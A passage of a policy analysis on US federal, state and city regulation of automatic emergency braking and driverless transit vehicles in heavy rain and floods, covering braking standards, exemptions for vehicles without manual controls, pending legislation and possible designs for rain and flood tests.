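Carmakers had argued this since the rule appeared. In June 2024 they petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, and in November the agency granted some requests but left the standard largely unchanged, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case in February after the new administration asked for time to review the rule. The group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with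 available technology, and objects most to the requirement that cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. It also warns that cars would brake unpredictably and that carmakers might withdraw some models.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years and about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car with AEB may not pass these tests, and the voluntary pledge behind much of the uptake covered only low speeds. The group's stronger point is that it is odd to delay a braking rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic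 braking.

The dispute puts a rough limit on how strict a rain requirement could be. If new cars cannot reliably avoid a mannequin in the dark on dry asphalt, most would presumably fail the same no-contact tests in heavy rain. A wet test that NHTSA could defend as practicable would need lower speeds or a pass mark that allowed some contact.

### The unfinished rule for heavy vehicles

Full-size buses would come under a separate rule, *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices*, which NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) proposed in July 2023. It would require AEB on vehicles above 10,000 pounds, a weight range that includes transit buses. But the proposed tests involve only a vehicle ahead, not a pedestrian. If London's casualty records are a guide, a final rule without pedestrian tests would miss the main danger a city bus poses to others.

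The two agencies planned to publish a revised proposal, called a supplemental notice of proposed rulemaking, in July 2026. Agencies may issue one when they have substantially changed a proposal or when considerable time has passed, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026). In late November, Land Line still described the notice as scheduled for 2026, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The notice could add pedestrian detection or narrow the range of vehicles covered. Recent descriptions of the plan mention only heavy trucks, which suggests that buses may be left out.

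Even a prompt rule would take years to affect new buses. FMVSS 127 gave carmakers more than five years to comply and may now give them more than seven. If NHTSA finished the heavy-vehicle rule in 2027 and allowed a similar period, the first buses built to it would appear in 2032 or later, and transit agencies would then take a decade or more to replace their fleets.

Truck drivers have raised objections that also apply to buses. Some told the agencies that AEB had braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that a system that works on a car may not work on a truck, because every load changes how the truck stops. A bus's load changes at every stop as passengers get on and off, and passengers can fall when the bus brakes.

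Broader federal policy also discourages new requirements. Under a January 2025 executive order, an agency that proposes a regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and offset any added cost. The government has labelled its AEB rulemakings deregulatory, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but a new rain test for buses would be hard to present that way.

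### Brake standards and the federal bus test

Federal rules cover how well a bus's brakes work when the driver presses the pedal. Standard No. 121 applies to air-braked buses, and *Standard No. 105; Hydraulic and electric brake systems* applies to many of the others. Under Standard No. 121, a bus must stop from 60 mph within 280 feet (85 m), full or empty, on a dry surface with good grip. Allowing for the time air brakes take to build pressure, that requires a deceleration of about 0.46 g.

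Every new US transit bus can therefore brake about 50% harder than the 0.3 g cap in the Washington State trial. The trial bus slowed at only 0.11 g under automatic control, presumably because of how the added system applied the brakes. Passing Standard No. 121 does not show that an automatic system can apply the same braking force.

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) runs a second check that is independent of the manufacturer. Before an agency can buy a new bus model with federal money, the model must be tested at a centre run by Pennsylvania State University. Federal grants cover up to 80% of a bus's price, so few manufacturers can afford to skip the tests. Until 2016 the centre only reported its results. METRO Magazine's *FTA rule to improve bus testing, safety, reliability* (2016) describes the change to a 100-point score with minimum standards. A bus that fails any of these standards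 is ineligible for federal money until the manufacturer fixes the fault.

The programme's brake tests cover more road conditions than FMVSS 127. A test driver makes a series of stops on a high-grip surface, a low-grip surface, and a split surface with high grip under the wheels on one side and low grip under the other. The split surface imitates a road that has dried unevenly, which matters for buses because unequal braking forces can turn a long vehicle out of its lane.

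These tests do not check whether a bus can detect pedestrians. PRIA's *Bus Testing Forms Get a Minor Bureaucratic Tune-Up* (2025), a summary of an FTA notice, lists the categories in which a bus must pass as maintainability, reliability, safety, performance (including braking), structural integrity, fuel economy, emissions and noise. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is not among them, and the notice did not seek to add it, only to continue the programme's paperwork unchanged. A manufacturer can therefore fit AEB to a bus, pass every federal test and sell it to a city without any federal body having seen the system brake for a person in wet or dry conditions.

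Still, this is the only place where a federal programme tests whole transit buses before purchase, and it already has slippery test surfaces. Adding a mannequin to those tests would be a much smaller step than writing a new FMVSS, although it would cover only buses bought with federal funds.

### Driverless vehicles without wipers

Some standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA is now rewriting them for vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. Two of the proposed changes concern rain and braking. Without such changes, a manufacturer needs a federal exemption for any vehicle that lacks the required equipment.

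NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), published on 16 March, would exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windscreen defogging, wiping and washing. Both standards cover buses as well as cars. A driverless bus converted from an ordinary model would still need wipers if it kept its steering wheel.

NHTSA argues that the standards exist to give a person a clear view, so they serve no safety purpose when there is no human driver. It expects lower costs and no harm to safety. The argument holds for sensors mounted outside the vehicle but is weaker for cameras behind the windscreen, which depend on the wipers as much as a driver does. A manufacturer that left out the wipers in such a design would need another way to keep the glass clear.

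NHTSA briefly warns that failing to monitor an automated driving system's sensors, or to clear obstructions from them, could count as a safety defect. It proposes no requirement to clean sensors, no test of whether cleaning works and no limit on how much detection range a wet sensor may lose.

In the same notice, NHTSA proposes an updated test of windscreen washing. A technician applies a mixture of 92.5% tap water, 5% saturated salt water and 2.5% coarse dust to the glass and lets it dry completely. The washers and wipers must then clear set areas of the windscreen in five cycles, down from ten. An equivalent test seems feasible for a lidar housing or a camera lens, with detection range measured before and after instead of the cleared area.

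The flood recall illustrates a drawback of treating a blocked sensor as a possible defect. Defect authority applies after a vehicle has shown the fault, and the manufacturer may then take months to find a remedy. But defect law also covers failures that nobody thought to write a test for, such as those on flooded roads.

In *CR Comments on FMVSS 103 and 104 for ADS* (2026), Consumer Reports accepted the logic of the exemption but argued that removing the driver shifts the visibility problem to the sensors instead of solving it. It asked NHTSA for specific, objective performance requirements for sensing in fog, rain, snow, frost and dirt. It cited its own survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a federal "vision test" for automated vehicles. The survey shows that the idea is popular but does not help with the hard task of choosing the rainfall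 rate, target and distance for the test.

The suppliers' trade association took nearly the same position. MEMA (2026) supported the exemption and asked NHTSA to consider a performance-based approach to cleaning and monitoring sensors, which would let manufacturers choose the technology. Its members make wipers and sensor-cleaning equipment, so they stand to gain from a cleaning requirement. MEMA was less keen on the tougher washing test for ordinary windscreens, which it said could force redesigns without a clear safety benefit, and it thought 180 days was too short a time to comply.

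### Driverless vehicles without a brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let vehicles without manual controls omit the brake pedal. The change concerns FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, so it would cover a small shuttle but not a city bus. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that stopping distances would stay the same. In the main test, the vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 70 m on a dry road with good grip.

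NHTSA has to redefine when a stop begins for driverless vehicles that have no brake pedal. In a car with a driver, stopping distance is measured from the moment the driver applies force to the pedal. In a driverless vehicle, it would be measured from the moment the automated system transmits its electronic braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Onboard systems would have to control the brakes, so a vehicle that relied solely on outside braking signals would not qualify. Manufacturers would also set their own equivalent of the permitted pedal force, now 65 to 500 newtons, according to The Brake Report (2026).

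NHTSA regards the two starting points as equivalent, and for testing brakes they are. Neither includes the time the driver takes to notice the danger. In the stopping formula, the test covers the deceleration a and only the last part of the delay t, from the command until the brakes take hold. If rain made the software a second slower to recognise a person, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h would go another 28 m before stopping, which is 40% of the permitted 70 m. The brake test would not measure this extra distance.

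The brake test for a car with a human driver also doesn't check whether the brakes are applied when they should be, but licensing, eyesight tests and traffic law apply to the driver. NHTSA acknowledges this gap. Covington (2026) quotes the agency calling whether the brakes act appropriately in a given situation "an independent question" about the automated driving system. The San Antonio car could have met every stopping distance in the standard and still not stopped, because its software never commanded a full stop.

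### Tests of what a driverless vehicle can detect

NHTSA has begun work on that independent question. It plans to identify the driving skills an automated system needs, which it calls behavioural competencies, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The regulatory agenda released in July 2026 lists this work at the pre-rule stage, before any proposal, and Sidley doubts that the current administration will finish it. The tests are supposed to address the conditions in which a system would be the sole driver, which could include rain and flooding. They would still have to be repeatable, the same requirement that keeps FMVSS 127 tests on a dry track.

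A smaller item on the agenda may be a more useful precedent. The rear-visibility standard, FMVSS 111, currently checks whether a driver can see a set of test cylinders behind the vehicle. For vehicles without a human driver, NHTSA plans a functional requirement for detecting the cylinders. The rule would then specify what a sensor must detect, using fixed objects in fixed positions. Repeating the test with water falling on the sensor would require a rainfall rate and a way to produce it, but the basic form of the requirement would already exist.

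## Federal permission for driverless transit vehicles

NHTSA has no test of how well a driverless vehicle drives, so the amount of federal scrutiny a shuttle gets depends mainly on whether it has a steering wheel and pedals. A city that wants to run a driverless 12-seat electric shuttle through its centre at up to 25 mph needs no federal approval of the shuttle's driving before it carries passengers, as long as the shuttle has ordinary controls and meets every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). A shuttle without those controls needs an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions, including limits on the weather in which the shuttle may run.

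### A shuttle with a steering wheel and pedals

New vehicles must meet the applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards at every level of automation, according to FTA's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs): Transit Bus Automation Policy* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and none of the standards covers how the software drives. No technical standards exist for automated buses and shuttles, and federal guidance for developers of automated driving systems is voluntary. A shuttle manufacturer therefore does not have to show any federal agency that its software can detect a pedestrian in the rain, or declare the rainfall rate at which the shuttle will stop running.

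Waymo's present robotaxis are ordinary cars with added sensors, so they did not need the federal approval required for a vehicle without a steering wheel, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

Established manufacturers have even more freedom during testing. A company that was certifying vehicles before December 2015 may test noncompliant ones on public roads without an exemption. A long-standing bus maker could therefore test a bus with no brake pedal, but a start-up would need permission.

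NHTSA came closest to a federal review of automated driving when it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme, in the last days of the Biden administration. Because the programme was voluntary, developers with weak systems would have had the most reason to stay out. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, industry comments suggested that few companies would have joined, and safety advocates objected that a voluntary programme was not comprehensive enough.

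### Two kinds of exemption

A shuttle with no driver's controls fails several standards, at least until NHTSA adopts the changes to its wiper and brake-pedal rules that it proposed in 2026. The manufacturer can apply for either of two exemptions:

| | Special exemption | General exemption (Part 555) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, demonstrations and five other listed uses | Sale or commercial service |
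| Fares | Barred in Zoox's 2025 exemption | Allowed, if state and local rules permit |
| Number of vehicles | Those listed in NHTSA's letter | Up to 2,500 a year on three of the four legal grounds |
| Public comment | None required | Required |
| Period | Set in NHTSA's letter | Two or three years of production |

NHTSA issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, for use in 31 states, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Five days after the fall in Columbus, NHTSA stopped EasyMile's shuttles from carrying passengers, which it could probably do because the shuttles were imported from France. Since April 2025, vehicles built in the United States have also qualified for the exemptions.

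General exemptions take their name, Part 555, from the section of the federal regulations that governs them. The manufacturer applies, not the transit agency, and it must satisfy at least one of four grounds:

- Meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship. This ground is open only to companies that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year and have tried in good faith to comply.
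- The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- The standard would stop it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

Most shuttle makers are small enough for the hardship ground, but a company that left out the steering wheel from the start would struggle to show that it had tried to comply. The overall safety ground fits better, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, succeeded with it. Zoox's vehicle is a small car with two facing rows of seats, so it is only a rough guide to how NHTSA would treat a shuttle. The closest case is the Origin shuttle from General Motors' Cruise unit. Levin reported in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that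 Cruise sought an exemption for the Origin and never received one.

In December 2024 NHTSA gave Zoox a report that listed several apparent failures by two of its vehicles to meet federal safety standards. Zoox applied for a special exemption in June 2025 and received it that August, on condition that it remove or cover all statements that its vehicle complied with the standards. In September 2025 it applied for a general exemption, which NHTSA granted on 30 July 2026. The general exemption waives parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wiping, defogging and brakes.

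Under the overall safety ground, NHTSA compares the vehicle with one that meets the waived standards, which does not directly test whether the software drives well. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. NHTSA addresses that concern mostly through the conditions it attaches to an exemption.

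### What an applicant must show about rain and pedestrians

In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, written for companies seeking general exemptions. The guidance separates the information that regulations require from information the agency would find helpful. An applicant must identify each standard it wants waived, describe how its vehicle differs from a compliant one, supply evidence for its legal ground, and explain why the exemption would serve the public interest. Everything specific to automated driving is optional, so an applicant may leave out how its vehicle handles rain, pedestrians or cyclists, although NHTSA warns that better supported applications are more likely to succeed.

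The suggested items would still give NHTSA a lot to work with. They include:

- the operating limits, with any weather that may affect the system, such as rain, snow, fog or high winds;
- the presence of children and of vulnerable road users, a term that covers pedestrians and cyclists;
- how the vehicle detects that it has left its limits, and what it does then;
- the safety case, with the thresholds the company uses to decide that the system is acceptably safe;
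- the hardest braking the software can command, and the shortest distance in which it can stop from top speed;
- where the sensors are, and how near and how far they can detect things.

The examples of weather and other conditions do not include standing water, although Waymo had recalled its cars because of flooded roads less than three months earlier.

The braking and sensor figures could mislead without a matching figure for rain. Suppose a shuttle can brake at 0.6 g and has sensors that reach 50 m. If its software normally brakes at 0.3 g to protect standing passengers, and heavy rain cuts the sensor range by 60%, a shuttle travelling at 25 mph still hits a person at about 14 mph, like the bus in the earlier rain example. The suggested braking items cover only the hardest stop and the shortest distance, so NHTSA would see the problem only if the company volunteered the other figures in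 its safety case.

NHTSA also suggests that applicants give the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles, which matters in a flood, when many vehicles need help at once. In San Francisco, remote staff took half an hour to move one stranded Waymo. At that rate, if one assistant looked after 15 shuttles and a storm stopped five of them, the last would wait two hours for help to begin.

### The conditions NHTSA can attach

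The law lets NHTSA grant a general exemption on whatever terms it considers appropriate. In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicles. Under the new approach, the grant permanently requires the company to accept oversight, and a separate document, the operational authorization, sets out where and how the vehicles may run. NHTSA can revise the authorization as the software improves or problems appear. It discusses the conditions with the company beforehand and publishes each authorization, so the public could see a change to a weather limit, but apparently only after NHTSA had made it.

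The conditions on Zoox's federal permission are the first example for a passenger vehicle without controls. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes the main ones. Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the automated system. NHTSA can order every vehicle to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk. The Straits Times adds that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where it runs.

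The ban on operating in adverse weather is the closest thing to a federal rain limit for driverless passenger vehicles. Its usefulness depends on how NHTSA and Zoox define adverse weather and who decides when the limit applies. In Atlanta, the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, so a ban tied to official warnings would have taken effect too late. Like Waymo's storm pauses, a ban stops the company from collecting data on how its vehicles perform in rain.

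If NHTSA gave the city's shuttle the same condition, riders would lose the service in every storm. The transit agency could ask for a looser limit later, but would first need wet-weather evidence, presumably from runs with a person on board who could take over. A shuttle without a steering wheel would need another way for that person to take control.

These conditions may also be temporary. NHTSA notes in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has rewritten the standards that assume a human driver. A new shuttle without a steering wheel could then go on sale like one with a steering wheel, with no federal weather limit, unless a standard for automated driving were already in force.

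Full-size buses would probably need exemptions for longer than light vehicles. The brake rewrite covers light vehicles, and NHTSA's list of further standards includes those for controls, lights, mirrors and stability control, but not the one for air brakes. NHTSA has published research on how to adapt the air-brake standard, but until the standard is changed, a 40-foot bus without a brake pedal would probably still need an exemption.

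### What the FTA requires of transit agencies

The FTA regulates the agencies that receive its money, and its checks on the vehicle are mostly paperwork. An agency buying an automated bus must check that it has the manufacturer's FMVSS label, complete a certification form and keep the form for later reviews. The bus must also be tested at Pennsylvania State University's test centre, but if it is based on a model already tested, the centre repeats only the tests likely to give significantly different results. The FTA may waive testing for up to five prototypes of a new type, but it rarely does.

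The tests apply to new bus models. An agency that adds an automated driving system to buses it already owns does not have to have them retested, just as Pierce Transit did not need further federal tests to add automatic braking. The FTA is considering whether automated buses need extra or different tests.

The FTA expects transit agencies to address rain, floods and crowds mainly in their own safety plans. Its safety rules require agencies to identify hazards, reduce the risks and check whether the measures work. The rules do not specifically mention automated vehicles, but the FTA expects an agency to assess the hazards of automation before it starts a service. A careful agency would list every underpass on the shuttle's route that floods and every stop where crowds form, and set a limit for each, but an agency could also just copy the manufacturer's operating limits into its plan. The FTA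 sets no minimum detection range or maximum water depth for judging either plan.

Another FTA rule, written with ordinary buses in mind, could leave an agency short of buses when bad weather keeps its driverless ones off the road. Agencies that run 50 or more vehicles on fixed routes should keep spares equal to no more than 20% of the vehicles they run at the busiest time. If an agency runs 100 driverless buses at peak and all 20 of its spares are conventional, it can provide only a fifth of its peak service when it takes the driverless buses off the road in a storm, even if it has enough drivers. If only half of the 100 buses were driverless, it could provide 70%. The FTA takes local circumstances into account, but the deviations it describes for recently bought buses are small and last at most two years.

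Federal purchasing rules also make it harder to choose a vehicle. U.S. components must make up more than 70% of a bus's component cost, and final assembly must take place in the United States, even for prototypes in pilot projects. This limits the choice of foreign shuttles and sensors, and the FTA warns agencies not to expect waivers. Large buses must normally last at least 12 years or 500,000 miles. The terms of an exemption last for the vehicle's life, so an agency that bought exempted buses could face changing federal conditions throughout those 12 years.

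Disability law may keep a staff member on board driverless vehicles for some time. Staff must help wheelchair users with ramps and securement when necessary, and the FTA wants more research on whether automatic equipment can meet the legal standard without staff. An attendant could also calm standing passengers after a sudden stop or lead people out of a shuttle surrounded by water. But the Tokyo collision showed that an attendant can do little to avoid hitting a pedestrian when the controls are slow or the warning is short.

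Staffing changes must also satisfy federal labour law. The Department of Labor must find that arrangements for affected employees are fair before most FTA grants can proceed. These arrangements preserve collective bargaining rights and protect workers from having their jobs made worse. Transit unions therefore have a formal say that taxi drivers facing robotaxis usually lack.

### What states and cities decide

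States decide whether a driverless vehicle may carry the public on their roads, and under what permits. Zoox's federal exemption did not allow it to charge fares everywhere. In California it would need further permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. An earlier permit from that commission, CPUC (2025), barred Zoox from taking payment for rides in test vehicles and from operating at any airport without the airport authority's approval. A state can also restrict a service after it has started, as California did when it banned Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

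Cities can have their own rules where state law allows. Washington, D.C., which is not part of a state, currently permits testing only with a human safety driver. A bill revised in November 2026 would allow limited passenger service by 2028, cap the number of automated vehicles at 800 and set accessibility requirements, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Some union officials there have said they do not oppose the technology but do not want drivers to be left behind.

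A city buying its own shuttle can also write its requirements into the contract, as London did for automatic braking. Federal law generally stops states and cities from setting vehicle safety standards that differ from an FMVSS on the same subject, but it lets them demand higher performance from vehicles they obtain for their own use. The city could require a detection range in heavy rain and ask to see the test. The FTA advises agencies to secure access to the data they need to oversee a service, and leaves ownership of the data to be settled in the contract. Without a clause guaranteeing access, a city might be unable to find out what its shuttle had detected before a collision.

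### What NHTSA can do after deployment

Once the shuttle is in service, NHTSA relies largely on reports of problems. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. In 2025, NHTSA revised the order to drop duplicate reports and the monthly reports that companies had to file even without crashes. From June 2025 to the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

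The totals are hard to interpret without the miles driven, and they leave out some of the events that matter most on a transit vehicle. The order covers crashes, so a sudden stop that throws a standing passenger to the floor without a collision may not count. A shuttle that stalls in floodwater without hitting anything would not count either, even if its passengers have to wade out. The FTA's own transit statistics do not fill this gap. Since 2020 agencies have been able to tick a box to mark a fleet as automated, but the FTA has no plans to expand reporting on automation.

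NHTSA can open an investigation when it sees a pattern in the reports. In May 2026 it opened one into the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. Its concerns included how the system changed lanes and responded to stationary objects partly blocking the road. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must recall the vehicles, though companies often recall them before that, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, which, like rain, scatters light on its way to a camera or lidar.

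NHTSA has stronger powers over exempted vehicles. It can suspend Zoox's authorization without first proving that a defect exists. It can also end a general exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that the company obtained with false information. Anyone may petition it to do so, so a transit union or pedestrian group could challenge an exempted shuttle this way. For a shuttle with a steering wheel, NHTSA would have only its usual powers over defects, even if the software were identical.

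Companies can also deploy vehicles first and argue with regulators about exemptions later. In September 2026 Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without human controls, because Tesla had put it into service in Austin without going through the exemption process.

### The performance standard that NHTSA has yet to propose

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to become one or more FMVSS. It had not proposed any by 31 July, when it reviewed its progress in the *Federal Register*, and no proposal appears to have followed by early December. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would first ask for public comments. He hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking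 Push* (2026).

That timetable is tight. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standard. A three-year project that began in July 2026 would run until about July 2029, six months after the deadline. The consortium may share results earlier, but rain and crowd tests are among the hardest to repeat consistently, so NHTSA would have good reason to leave them until last.

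On 24 June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global technical regulation on automated driving. The draft NHTSA put out for comment would require manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use. NHTSA calls the regulation the first unified global framework for fully driverless vehicles. But it has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes it into a rule, a process Covington describes as lengthy and uncertain.

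A safety case is also hard to reconcile with self-certification, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A test with a fixed mannequin gives that certainty but covers only the conditions of the test.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

Congress could require safety cases without waiting for NHTSA. Three bills deal with the question or with the exemption process:

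| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD America 250 Act | Require safety cases and crash reports for automated commercial vehicles, under the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) | A House committee approved it in late May |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles, and allow vehicles without manual controls | Under consideration in mid-2026 |
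| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 | Give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request, and require it to review the FMVSS every four years | Under consideration in mid-2026 |

The BUILD America 250 Act is the most detailed on operating limits. The committee's draft would require a manufacturer to document that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, the documentation must fully describe the operating limits and explain how the system recognises the edge of those limits, responds to vulnerable road users and comes to a safe stop. For a shuttle, that should mean explaining how it would recognise a flooded underpass, which is more than Part 555 requires. But the bill's summary includes no rainfall rate or detection distance, and a comparison with human drivers based on average crash rates could hide poor performance in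 storms.

The bill mainly renews federal funding for roads and transit, so its automated vehicle provisions depend on whether the whole bill passes. Baker Donelson judged in August that the congressional efforts had stalled. *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*, which The Trucker reprinted from the September/October issue of a trade magazine, still described a Senate version as upcoming.

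Developers have largely supported the BUILD America 250 Act, partly because it would let the FMCSA override some state rules. The Department of Transportation also wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork. Labour's position on the bills is less clear than its position on Zoox's exemption. Covington reports that unions were among the critics of Zoox's application, while industry groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability organisations supported it. Judging by their complaint about AV STEP, safety advocates seem to prefer a compulsory safety case to a voluntary one, but they have also pressed NHTSA for specific tests of how sensors perform in bad weather, which the House bill would not set.

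It is unclear how much of the BUILD America 250 Act would apply to a city's own buses, because the bill would adapt the federal motor carrier regulations, most of which exempt transport by state and local governments. A private contractor might therefore need a safety case for a shuttle that a transit agency could run without one. The bill would require a human operator on board automated school buses, but the summaries mention no such requirement for transit buses, which often carry standing passengers.

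## Four ways to write a rain and flood threshold

NHTSA has not yet proposed a performance standard for automated driving, so the form of any rule on heavy rain and floods is undecided. The agency could test vehicles in artificial rain, hold each vehicle to operating limits its manufacturer declares, have someone review a safety case, or require a low crash rate in service. Rain tests and crash-rate requirements would suit buses with automatic emergency braking as well as driverless vehicles. Operating limits matter mainly for driverless vehicles, which have no driver to take over.

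### A track test in set rain

A rule of this kind might require a bus travelling at 25 mph, in rain of 25 mm/h, to avoid a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h in at least 19 of 20 runs. Allowing one collision would make the result more repeatable than the no-contact rule in FMVSS 127. A system that avoids the target 99% of the time would pass the test about 98% of the time, but one that avoids it only 90% of the time would still pass 39% of the time, so NHTSA might want more runs.

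ADAC and the AAA have run similar tests on cars, but only to inform consumers. The design's main advantage as a federal rule is that it suits self-certification. Its main weakness is that "25 mm/h" can mean different rain at different tracks.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites measurements by ROADVIEW, a European research project, at two facilities. At a setting of 50 mm/h, about 31 mm/h fell at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, and about 39 mm/h at PAVIN, a rain and fog hall run by the French research body Cerema. The error changes with the setting. CARISSMA's 10 mm/h setting produced 8.7 mm/h, and PAVIN's 17 mm/h setting produced 19 mm/h.

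Differences of this size could decide whether a bus passes the test. Suppose a bus's lidar detects a person at 50 m in dry weather and, extrapolating the trend from the Virginia track, loses 1% of that range for every 1 mm/h of rain. At the 50 mm/h setting, the lidar's range would be about 34 m at CARISSMA and 30 m at PAVIN. The bus needs 27 m to stop from 25 mph when braking at 0.3 g, so it would pass at both. In natural rain of 50 mm/h, the lidar's range would be 25 m and the bus would hit the person at about 7 mph.

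Rain also varies within a single facility. In the paper, researchers from Tongji and Tsinghua universities in China measured it at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long beneath three overhead nozzles, with the equipment on its "drizzle" setting throughout. The average rainfall along six lengthwise paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. The area is about as wide as a bus, so sensors at the two front corners could get very different amounts of rain.

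The drops differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. Much of the artificial rain consisted of small, slow drops. Drop size affects how rain scatters light, even when the same depth of water falls. In an earlier lidar test that the researchers cite, the number of points returned from the target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The team that ran the test attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles.

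The researchers propose replacing the equipment's setting with an equivalent rainfall for the path that the vehicle drives. They calculate it in four steps:

- At each point i on the path, they measure the rainfall Rᵢ and the mix of drop sizes and speeds.
- They compare that mix with natural rain of similar intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. This gives a realism score wᵢ, where 1 would be a perfect match.
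- They average the rainfall along the path, giving more weight to the realistic points: R = Σwᵢ·Rᵢ / Σwᵢ.
- They add an uncertainty band based on how much the rain varies along the path. They widen it if the realism scores are low, and again if a lidar's readings of a dummy 20 m away fall outside the range recorded in natural rain.

| Path | Average measured rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
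|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

Paths I and IV received almost the same average rainfall, but Path I is equivalent to natural rain of about 8 mm/h and Path IV to about 12 mm/h. The researchers recommend Paths IV and VI, which have the narrowest uncertainty bands. A federal test could specify an equivalent rainfall, a maximum uncertainty band and a minimum realism score, and let the track operator choose the nozzles.

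The method is not ready for heavy rain. Its natural-rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, and the researchers tested it at one facility, on one setting. Even the recommended paths score less than half of what a perfect match would. The rain field would also have to be much longer than 7.2 m for a bus that needs 27 m to stop. An international standards group is developing methods for testing sensors in bad weather, which could eventually give NHTSA a procedure to cite.

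NHTSA could instead test how far away the bus detects the target. A rule based on the measure that Jiang and colleagues proposed would require the system to detect a pedestrian at the bus's own stopping distance with a set probability. This would separate poor detection from weak brakes. But the measure relies on the software's confidence scores, and one company's score of 0.5 may not mean the same as another's. NHTSA would also need data from inside the system, which it would not need to test whether the bus hits a target.

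A flood test would be easier to reproduce than a rain test, because a technician can measure the depth of still water with a ruler. The vehicle would have to stop before a dip containing 30 cm of muddy water but drive through one containing 3 cm. Without the shallow dip, a manufacturer could pass by making the vehicle stop for every puddle. The dips would need realistic slopes, because a vehicle can estimate depth from the shape of the road, and unannounced depths, because a manufacturer could otherwise map the test basin in advance.

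### Declared operating limits

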